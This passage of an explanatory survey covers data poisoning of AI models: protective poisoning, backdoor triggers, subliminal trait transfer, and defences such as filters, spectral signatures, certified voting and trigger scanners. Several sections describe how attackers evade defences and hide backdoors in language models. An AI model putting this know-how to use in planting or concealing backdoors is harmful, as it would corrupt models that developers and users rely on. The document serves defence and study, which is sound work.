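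The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the model did not train on the data, not the probability that the developer is innocent. An owner who tests a thousand models that were not trained on the data should expect about one p-value below 0.001. A value of 10⁻⁵⁵ practically rules out luck, but a court might still ask whether the secret had leaked, or whether the owner had chosen it after seeing the model's output. Depositing the secret with a third party before publication would settle the second question. The test also can't show how the developer got the data, which might have come from someone else's copy.

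For now, the poison is easy to remove. It reads like a string of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier marked every poisoned text as low quality, so a developer could delete it all without knowing what it was for. The owner also needs to know how the suspect model splits text into tokens and must be able to see its most likely predictions. Some commercial services reveal those predictions, but the owner could not test a criminal group's private model this way. Bouaziz and colleagues leave open whether the secret survives fine-tuning and other later stages of training.

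### Copying a model from its answers

Someone can copy many of a model's abilities without stealing its weights or training data. In distillation, they collect many answers from a strong model, called the teacher, and train another model, the student, on them. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) warn that this can give malicious groups a powerful model without the original's safeguards. Because the student trains on the teacher's answers, the teacher's owner can poison them.

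Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the teacher chooses each token. A language model normally picks tokens at random, favouring the more probable ones. Their method gives each possible token a score,

> ln p / τ + λΔ

and favours tokens with higher scores. Here p is the teacher's usual probability for the token, and τ controls how random the choice is. Δ estimates how much harm the token would do to a student that trained on it, and λ sets how much that harm counts.

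The owner cannot see the real student, so the method estimates Δ with a stand-in model. It slightly shifts the weights of a copy of the stand-in to make the copy worse at a task such as mathematics, then checks which tokens have become more likely. Training on those tokens should shift a student's weights in the same harmful direction.

In a mathematics test, the teacher could still answer 70 per cent of questions correctly while training on its answers made students worse than not training on them. Making the teacher's choices more random did students the same harm only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 per cent. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that a student loses about 40 per cent of its accuracy when the teacher loses 20 per cent. The teacher's loss is a serious drawback for its owner, because honest customers get the worse answers too.

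The effect may also wear off with further training. Javaheri and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested students straight after distillation, although a serious copier would probably then use reinforcement learning. They tried three strengths of poison, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two weaker poisons performed almost as well as one trained on clean answers. The strongest poison did lasting damage to the student, but it also made the teacher perform very badly. The student in this test had only half a billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

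Companies also protect their models by withholding information. GPT, Claude and Gemini models show users a summary of their reasoning instead of the full text. Javaheri and colleagues found that this does not prevent copying, because after reinforcement learning, student models that learned from summaries improved about as much as those that had seen the full reasoning. The researchers told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results before publication.

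### Has protective poisoning affected a deployed model?

There is no good public evidence that any of these methods has changed the weights of a model in general use. The results for Nightshade, *Winter Soldier* and antidistillation sampling come from models that researchers trained or updated themselves. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but that does not show how many poisoned pictures they posted or how many were used to train a model.

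The poison may have worked even if no damage is visible. A developer whose new image model drew cats instead of dogs would probably notice before release and go back to an older version, which Shan and colleagues describe as one of the few remedies. The developer would have lost a training run, and the public might never hear about it. Training on faulty code could have a subtler effect that outsiders would struggle to distinguish from a model's ordinary mistakes.

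Developers may also tolerate some poisoned data. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that they accept it from Reddit because they value the site's human writing.

### Self-defence or sabotage?

The main argument for protective poisoning is that data owners have few other ways to refuse the use of their work in training. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and artists can join opt-out lists, but Shan and colleagues note that developers can ignore both and that outsiders have no reliable way to check. Poisoned pictures don't affect developers who respect a refusal, and Shan and colleagues hope the risk of poison will encourage developers to pay for licences.

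An artist can still benefit from Nightshade when a developer detects it, because throwing the altered pictures away keeps them out of the training data, as the opt-out list was supposed to do. But the artist gains nothing if the developer can remove the changes and train on the cleaned pictures.

An essay in Stuff (2026) compares data poisoning to civil disobedience and to sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, agrees that people can often manipulate models, but finds it hard to call this resistance to the exploitation of creative work. The strongest objection is that poisoning can harm third parties, as the salted sugar affects hotel guests. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a large risk of such collateral damage.

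How much harm users suffer depends on the poison. A user can see that an image generator has drawn a cat instead of a dog, but may not notice that a coding assistant has reversed a check in a payment system. People who had no part in taking the training data could then lose money.

Poison on the open web can also harm developers it was not meant for. A university project may collect the same pages as a company that ignores opt-outs, and the project probably has fewer people to clean its data. This weakens the argument that poisoning helps the less powerful side.

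The law is uncertain and probably varies between methods. An artist who alters pictures on their own website seems to face less legal risk than someone who posts false claims about a living person on another company's platform. Laws against computer misuse often cover deliberate interference with a computer system, but a website owner could reply that they never invited the crawler. A company that secretly gave paying customers worse answers might have to justify that to them.

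Tracing is the easiest use to justify, because the planted secret does not change the model's ordinary answers. Bouaziz and colleagues found no significant difference between poisoned and clean models on standard tests. But tracing does not stop anyone from using the data, so it helps the owner only if a court, a regulator or public pressure makes the developer respond to the result.

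## Can poisoned data be kept out or found before training?

Artists who poison their pictures rely on developers not noticing. Before training begins, developers can look for poison, whoever planted it, by checking where the data came from or searching the data itself.

### Records, signatures and hashes

A provenance record shows where data came from and who changed it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) lists metadata, content fingerprints and watermarks as the three usual ways to establish this. If an insider adds 50 lines to a fine-tuning file after the last filter has run, a good record shows who added them and when. A developer who finds one poisoned file can also use the record to trace everything else from the same source.

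For a web page, though, the provenance record usually starts with the crawler, so it can't show who wrote a comment on the page. Many datasets also lack good records. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which found licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections.

Digital signatures let users verify that nobody has tampered with a file in transit, according to *Sentry* (2025). The publisher calculates a hash of the file and signs it with a private key, and anyone who downloads the file can check the signature with the publisher's public key. This could also have exposed the fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face, provided that OpenAI signed its models and people checked the signatures. But a dishonest publisher, or someone who has stolen the private key, can still sign a poisoned dataset.

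In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combine signed records of each step in a pipeline with trusted hardware and a transparency log, a public record that nobody can change unnoticed. They tested a prototype on two pipelines. Carlini and colleagues recommend similar logs for web datasets, because a compromised maintainer couldn't give different people different versions without anyone noticing. A log doesn't show whether a dataset's captions are true.

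For datasets that are only lists of links, discarding every file whose hash no longer matches stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it can also discard much of the data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of one dataset with what its links returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, including any that a website had only resized or re-encoded.

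A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of these images, but attackers can craft a poisoned image with a matching hash. Even an exact hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer first saw it, so an image that was already poisoned by then will pass the check.

### Snapshots, contributors and limits per source

If Wikipedia's snapshot program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place all day to be sure of getting it into the snapshot. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so a single edit would have roughly a one in ten chance of being copied. Carlini and colleagues calculate that copying in random order would protect 89.5 per cent of articles, assuming the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

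They also propose holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections trusted editors make in that time. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. The editors have to be trusted, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete genuine text. Neither method helps much with articles that few people watch, or with edits that look correct to a human reader.

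Another defence is to vet contributors, so that strangers can't freely supply data. Graf and colleagues suggest that websites require a login to comment and limit how fast anyone can post. WordPress, a program for running websites, ran 85.2 per cent of the pages with comments in their sample, so safer default settings in WordPress could make a large difference. Developers could also give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or compare two crawls of a page and treat new comments as suspect. None of these measures reveals a contributor's intentions, and a hired annotator who plans to cheat can pass an identity check.

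Limiting how much data each source can contribute reduces the influence of any one contributor. If the broadband company accepted at most five conversations per account, a fraudster who needed 250 would have to run 50 accounts. A cap on pages per website would restrain a propaganda network with 150 domains, but not someone who leaves one comment on each of 6,000 sites. The developer can count accounts and domains but often can't tell how many people control them.

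Carlini and colleagues also mention accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many sites. But repetition is weak evidence that data is trustworthy, because unrelated websites also copy propaganda, as they did with Chinese state media.

### Duplicates and low-quality text

Developers already discard a lot of text, mostly for reasons other than security. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical process for removing duplicates. The process deletes exact copies, uses a fast method called MinHash to find likely near-copies, and then compares most of those token by token. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) reports that removing exact and near duplicates cut 11.6 per cent of the tokens from its collection.

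MinHash treats each document as a set of overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. The method summarises each document in groups of hashes and pairs up documents that have a whole group in common. With the settings in *FineWeb2* (2025), 14 groups of eight hashes, the chance of pairing two documents is

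> 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Deduplication has about a 92 per cent chance of matching two documents whose similarity is 0.8, and a 5 per cent chance when it is 0.5. An attacker who posts the same article on a thousand sites will therefore lose nearly all the copies. However, FineWeb2 records how many copies each document had and repeats some documents on that basis, so heavy copying could regain a little influence.

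Planted comments are much harder to catch this way. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged about 38 words. If the same comment appears on two otherwise unrelated pages of 1,000 words, their similarity s is below 0.02, and MinHash will almost never pair them. Consistent with this, adding a deduplication step did not change how many of the comments survived.

An attacker can also vary whole documents. Hu and colleagues had a language model write poisoned documents across 20 technical fields, with 500 topics in each field and 50 styles, such as forum answers and manual pages. This gives 500,000 possible combinations, and every document carries the same hidden rule.

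Quality filters catch clumsy poison, such as the strings of unrelated words that Bouaziz and colleagues used to trace a dataset. A filter could also look for fake chat transcripts, which many attacks use, but this would help less if plain prose works as well for the attacker, and the evidence on that conflicts. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival. In their largest model, the comments raised the preference for that company by 18 to 19 percentage points, whether or not they had labels such as "User" and "Assistant". After clean fine-tuning, the labelled comments still had an effect of two to three points, while the unlabelled ones had none. In Hu and colleagues' coding agents, by contrast, the effect of prose outlasted that of transcripts. Graf's team planted an opinion and Hu's planted a rule for action, so a transcript filter might weaken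 the first kind of attack but not the second.

### What a filter's error rates mean

Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents, and an attacker needs 250 to survive, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor. The attacker must plant

> 250 / (1 − 0.99) = 25,000 documents

On average, this would leave 250 after filtering, so the attacker would fall short about half the time. Planting 27,000 would raise the chance of success to about 90 per cent. For the comment attack, such a filter would increase the number of posts needed from about 6,300 to 630,000.

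Existing filters can be far weaker than this. StarCoder2's filters let through 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code. At that rate, an attacker would need to plant only 267 files for 250 to get through.

The filter can also discard clean documents by mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of 200 million, the developer loses 200,000, which hardly matters in pretraining. False flags matter much more if people have to review what the filter flags, because they would have 224,750 documents to check, only 11 per cent of them poisoned. At two minutes each, that is about 7,500 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. For a collection the size of FineWeb, with 24.5 billion documents, the same error rate would produce 24.5 million false alarms.

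These calculations assume that the filter catches each poisoned document independently, with the same probability. That is often wrong, because an attacker's documents tend to resemble each other. A filter may catch all 25,000 or miss them all, depending on whether it detects their shared style. An attacker who can test the filter beforehand could keep only the documents that pass and plant little more than 250. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can do this with any filter a developer has published. Keeping a filter secret makes testing harder, but also prevents outside researchers from finding its flaws.

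### Removing outliers

Another approach is to discard training examples that look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways of doing this. Each scores every example and removes a fixed share, such as the most unusual 5 per cent of each class.

| Defence | Examples it removes |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the centre of their class |
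| Slab | Those far from that centre, measured along the line between the two class centres |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | Those that depart from the main patterns of variation in the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

These defences stopped every earlier attack that the team tried. The team then designed new attacks to get past them. With the defences in place, adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3 to 24 per cent, and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent.

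The nearest-neighbour defence fails because attackers can place poisoned examples close together. In the earlier nearest-mean classifier example, the attacker placed 25 points at 20. Each has 24 neighbours at a distance of zero, so this test would rank them as the most normal points in the dataset. An L2 defence might still remove them, since it compares points with the centre of the class, which a small amount of poison barely moves. An attacker facing that type of defence looks for the most damaging points that would pass it.

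To get past the loss defence, the attacker first picks model weights that fit the training data well but produce many errors on test data. The attacker then searches for poisoned examples that steer training towards those weights and have a low loss under them.

Koh and colleagues studied only simple linear classifiers, and gave their attacker the clean training data, the test data and full knowledge of the defence. A real attacker would know less, but the result shows that a defence's success against old attacks is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who has studied it.

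The same problem has appeared in newer models. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) uses ordinary words as triggers and related content as the attacker's chosen output. In its tests on a fashion dataset, the ranges of distances measured for clean and poisoned examples largely overlapped, so no cut-off would have separated them.

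### Spectral signatures

Some poison looks normal in the raw data but stands out inside a trained network. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this to find mislabelled images that carry a trigger. The developer needs an upper limit, k, on how many poisoned images one class might contain, and then follows these steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
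2. For each image xᵢ with a given label, record R(xᵢ), the list of signals in one of the network's later layers.
3. Calculate the average of these lists, m, and subtract it from each one.
4. Find v, the direction in which the resulting lists vary most. The standard tool for this is singular value decomposition.
5. Give each image the score ((R(xᵢ) − m) · v)², which measures how far it lies from the average in that direction.
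6. Remove the 1.5k images with the highest scores.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then train a new network on what is left.

The method works because the network has learned to respond strongly to the trigger. Suppose that 5 per cent of the images labelled "bird" are poisoned, and that the clean images average 0 along v and the poisoned ones average 10. The overall average is 0.5, so a typical clean image scores about 0.25 and a typical poisoned one about 90.

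Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In many runs the method removed all of them. In the worst case they highlight, 57 of 250 remained, but the trigger worked on the new network only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent before the removal. This backdoor was also the least effective of the group. The backdoors that worked best were generally the easiest to remove, presumably because the network responded to them most strongly.

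The researchers proved that the method can separate clean and poisoned images when

> ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average signals for clean and poisoned images, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when the share is 5 per cent and about 24σ apart when it is 1 per cent, so it becomes harder to meet as poison gets rarer. The method may still work at smaller distances.

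It also removes a lot of good data. A developer who allows for 250 poisoned images per class discards 375 from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded images are clean. The developer also has to train a network before finding anything. That is affordable for small classifiers, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code. For a large language model, it would mean paying for a training run just to inspect the data. The method would also need changes to work on pretraining text, which has no labels to sort it by.

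### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar idea. A poisoned network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons, so its internal signals should differ too.

One method trains a network on the untrusted data and records the signals in its last hidden layer for each example. For each label, it compresses each example's signals to ten numbers and divides the examples into two clusters. It produces two clusters even if none of the data is poisoned, so the developer has to judge whether either one is suspicious.

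The most reliable test was to retrain without one cluster and see how the new network classified it. The network mostly gave clean examples their existing label and poisoned examples the label of their true class. A test that needs less computation compares the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15 per cent poisoned data usually split 85 to 15.

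With 10 per cent of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97 per cent of examples correctly, compared with 58.6 per cent when the researchers clustered the raw images. It made no errors on road signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature. But the tests poisoned a large share of a class, between 10 and 33 per cent. The size test in particular would be of little use if an attacker poisoned one example in a thousand. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that clean and poisoned examples are hard to separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

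Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found a way for an attacker to get around the method without controlling the training, which Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way to do. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, the attacker puts the trigger on a set of images but leaves some of them correctly labelled. The network then has to combine the trigger with the image's real content instead of relying on the trigger alone, so the poisoned examples end up closer to the clean ones.

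The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger once the model is trained. Different images carry different parts of the trigger, so they don't form a neat cluster. Qi and colleagues report that these attacks evaded both activation clustering and spectral signatures and still worked well.

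### Traits hidden in innocuous data

All these methods look for something unusual in individual examples or in the network's response to them. Recent work on language models suggests that poison may have no such feature. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a 2025 result by Cloud and colleagues, who gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it produce unrelated data, such as number sequences. A student model trained on the numbers also came to like owls. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning. It depended on the two models sharing a base model, and it nearly vanished when they came from different families.

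The signal seems to be concentrated in a few tokens. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Hiding those tokens during training mostly removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that in a typical training example, five tokens carried about 70 per cent of the measured difference between a biased teacher and a neutral one. A developer could in principle remove such tokens, but finding them means comparing teachers with different traits, which requires access to the teacher and some idea of the trait. The guess might not have to be exact, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that transfer is strong within groups of similar traits.

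In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) largely removed the need for a shared base model, which had made subliminal learning look like a limited threat. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 ordinary requests concisely. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, or that another model flagged for any hint of favour towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. One answer, to a temperature conversion, was 59°.

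Models from several other families still picked up the preference. When asked about their favourites after training on the pro-Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96 per cent of answers, Llama-3.1-8B in 74 per cent and Gemma-4-12B in only 6 per cent. Models trained on clean data never named him.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences. Some were unrealistically strong, including a language model filter that was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked. This filter had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, but it flagged at most 5.8 per cent of this data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the filtered data.

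| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% at random, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies, tuned to the attack | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language model told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on known poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
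| Rewriting every answer with another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. For this model, rewriting cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets, though the rate for the United Kingdom went up. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of rewriting marginal, which understates it. Still, no defence stopped the attack reliably.

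Nobody knows exactly what in the poisoned data transfers the preference. Draganov and colleagues suspect that most models learn similar associations between a topic and subtle habits of wording. Answers to open-ended requests, which leave more room for such habits, transferred the preference much more effectively than answers to narrower ones. But when the team produced poisoned data by adjusting a model's internal signals instead of instructing it, the text openly praised the target yet mostly transferred the preference less well, a result they describe as confusing.

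The attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. By default, every example in these datasets was poisoned, and the version with a trigger used a dataset that was half poisoned. An attacker would therefore have to supply a large part of a fine-tuning set, which a developer can prevent by limiting how much data comes from any one source or model.

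A limit of that kind would do little against a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents. But those documents have to link a trigger to a behaviour, and a filter can look for that link. A developer therefore needs both limits and filters, and an attacker who gets a few hundred well-disguised documents past them may still succeed.

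## Can training resist poison, or a poisoned model be found and repaired?

Poison that gets past a developer's filters may still do no harm if the training method limits how much a few examples can change the model. If the poison does change the model, the developer has to find and undo the change, usually without knowing the trigger.

### Medians instead of means

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a minority of bad data cannot distort much. In the earlier nearest-mean example, two classes of 100 points each had means of 0 and 10. Adding 25 poisoned points at 20 to the first class moved the boundary from 5 to 7.

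Suppose the classifier uses each class's median, the middle value when the points are in order, instead of its mean. The first class now has 125 points, so its median is the 63rd. The poisoned points are all at the far end, so the 63rd is genuine. If every genuine point were at 0, the median would be 0 and the boundary would return to 5. If the points follow the bell curve from the earlier example, the median is about 0.6 and the boundary about 5.3. The error rate for the second class is then about 1 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent with means.

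Changing the poisoned points' values from 20 to 2,000 doesn't affect the median, because the median depends only on the order of the points. An attacker would need about as many poisoned points as genuine ones to put the median wherever they liked.

Researchers have extended this idea to neural networks, even though a network has no single middle value to calculate. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites a 2019 training method by Diakonikolas and colleagues. If the clean data meet certain statistical assumptions, the method provably produces a model close to the one clean data would have given. This guarantee is less reassuring against a backdoor, because a poisoned model can be close to a clean one on almost every input.

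### Training many models and taking a vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given prediction. Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation, gets its proof from a vote:

1. Calculate a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part. Fix the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so that the same part always produces the same classifier.
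3. Show each new input to all k classifiers and choose the label with the most votes. Number the labels in advance, and let the lower number win a tie.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so adding or deleting one example cannot move the others to a different part. Each addition or deletion therefore changes one part, one classifier and at most one vote.

Suppose label A wins with n_A votes and label B comes second with n_B. The worst a single poisoned example can do is switch one vote from A to B, which narrows the gap by two. After r poisoned examples, the gap is still at least n_A − n_B − 2r. Label A keeps winning while that number is above zero, or equal to zero if A wins ties. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

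> r ≤ (n_A − n_B − t) / 2

where t is 0 if A would win a tie with B and 1 if it would lose. With more than two labels, the developer makes the same calculation for each rival and takes the smallest answer.

Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote 620 to 380 for class A. Adding 120 examples could at worst tie the vote at 500 each, so the prediction is safe against 120 added examples if A wins ties and 119 if it doesn't. Altering an existing example counts as deleting one and adding another, which can affect two parts of the training data, so the guarantee covers only about 60 altered examples.

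The proof holds whatever the poison looks like, even if the attacker knows the hash. It also covers deletions, which Fendley and colleagues describe as an understudied kind of poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

The defence lowers accuracy because each classifier trains on a small fraction of the data. The last column below gives the number of added or deleted examples at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

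| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (50,000 images) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Road signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

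Digits are easy to recognise, so a classifier can learn something useful from 50 of them. The method works much less well on photographs. Nine examples are 0.018 per cent of CIFAR-10, and a single network trained on the whole dataset is normally more than 90 per cent accurate. Tran and colleagues planted at least 250 images in their backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, far more than this proof covers, although the vote might still have resisted some of them in practice.

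Adding parts raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of parts, but it also weakens each classifier and makes the votes closer. For photographs, going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both accuracy and the typical guarantee.

Training takes fairly little compute because the parts are small. Each of the 1,200 digit classifiers took about 20 seconds to train on one graphics processor, for a total of 6.6 hours. The larger computing load comes after training, when every input has to go through all 1,200 classifiers.

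The results are much better if the attacker can change labels but not images, as when a developer trusts its images but not its annotators. In that case, Levine and Feizi let every classifier share a description of the images that a network had learned from the whole dataset without labels. With 1,000 parts, the vote was 89 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 changed training labels.

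Later work improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cuts the data into smaller pieces and uses each piece in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If that is true, a task that needs 1,000 clean examples could tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned ones in a dataset of 50,000, whatever method the developer used. Voting would then already be within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

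#### Why language models are harder

The method is poorly suited to large language models, as the 250-document backdoor shows. A developer needs at least 500 parts to guarantee anything against 250 added documents, and even then the guarantee applies only when all 500 models agree. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens into 500 parts leaves about 12 billion for each, which is as much as Souly and colleagues used to train their smallest model, with 600 million parameters. The developer would have 500 small models instead of one large one, and would have to run them all to produce each word.

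Voting also suits short answers from a fixed list better than free-form text, because two good replies to the same question rarely match word for word. The models could vote on one token at a time, but the attacker would then need to change the result of only one vote in an answer of several hundred tokens.

A vote among fewer models might still help, though without a proof. In the same experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed at every model size, and spreading 250 evenly over three models would leave each with fewer than 100. An attacker who knew the hash could write documents that all landed in one part, but would then control only one of the three models. The experiments did not test such a vote. For now, the method is most practical for classifiers, such as spam filters, and perhaps for small models that screen a chatbot's answers.

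### Guarantees about averages and probabilities

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published an earlier kind of certificate in 2017. Levine and Feizi explain that it puts an upper limit on the model's average error, assuming that the test data and the clean training data come from similar sources. This would reassure someone worried about general damage, but it guarantees nothing about any individual input, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor or an attack on one target.

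Differential privacy offers a third kind of guarantee. Researchers designed it to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. In training, the developer caps how much each example can move the weights and then adds random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that adding or removing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If an outcome has probability p after clean training, then after m poisoned examples its probability is at most

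> e^(mε) × p

If ε is 0.1 and the model would have a 1 per cent chance of learning some wrong answer without poisoning, ten poisoned examples could raise that chance to at most 2.7 per cent. With 50, the formula gives 148 per cent, which is no limit. Protection against hundreds of poisoned documents would need a very small ε, which would mean adding so much noise that the model would learn less from all its training data.

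### Searching a finished model for a trigger

These guarantees rarely extend to large models, so a developer may also want to inspect the model after training. Anyone who downloads a model and never sees its training data may want to inspect it too.

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers, is the best-known early tool for this. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to almost any image. Making a network label every road sign as a speed limit normally takes a large patch. If an attacker has trained the network to give that label whenever a small yellow square is present, a patch about that size is enough. The tool flags any label whose patch is much smaller than the median. It assumes a small, fixed trigger and a short list of possible outputs.

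A chatbot has no such list. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that searches of this kind struggle with language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. Their own scanner, developed at Microsoft, narrows the search by getting the model to reproduce its training data. It needs the model's files, but no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour:

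1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and collect 510 continuations with different settings. Some of these closely match training examples. In the backdoored models the team examined, more of them matched poisoned examples than clean ones.
2. Find strings of characters that keep recurring in the continuations.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions. A piece scores highly if the model's attention heads process it almost separately from the question, if the answer becomes more predictable, and if it differs from the usual answer.
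4. Take the ten highest-scoring pieces and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour drastically.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with a backdoor that always produced the same hostile sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. In most of the missed cases, the true trigger had dropped out at the second or third step. On the fixed-sentence backdoors, the scanner did better than two earlier tools, BAIT and ICLScan, which both performed worse than their developers had reported.

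There were no false alarms, but the team tested only 13 clean models. If the true rate were 20 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 13. Even a 1 per cent rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms in a scan of the 3.27 million model repositories on Hugging Face.

A backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger, which helps the scanner. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and warns that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

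The method may also fail to find poison from the web. The team made 45 of its 47 test models itself and assumed that the backdoor came from fine-tuning. A model might be less able to reproduce 250 documents that it saw once each among billions of others during pretraining, so the first step could find nothing.

#### Testing scanners on hundreds of models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. The imagined defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but lacks the training data, a clean copy for comparison, and any assurance that there is a backdoor.

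The simplest method, which worked best, tried about 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates, so the test shows that a trigger often stands out when someone tries it, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

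Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found one and kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them. Jailbreaks also made the ranking harder to interpret. In one model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens produced the wrong label, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false positives by measuring how strongly each token suppressed the model's usual safe behaviour. They also argue that if almost anything can jailbreak a model, that alone is a reason to suspect it.

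Some triggers are topics rather than specific strings. One attack makes a model hostile whenever a certain public figure comes up, and a search for odd tokens would not reveal it. In another, researchers trained a model on phrases that referred to Joe Biden, and the backdoor also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. An auditor could find this kind of trigger by testing a broad enough list of topics.

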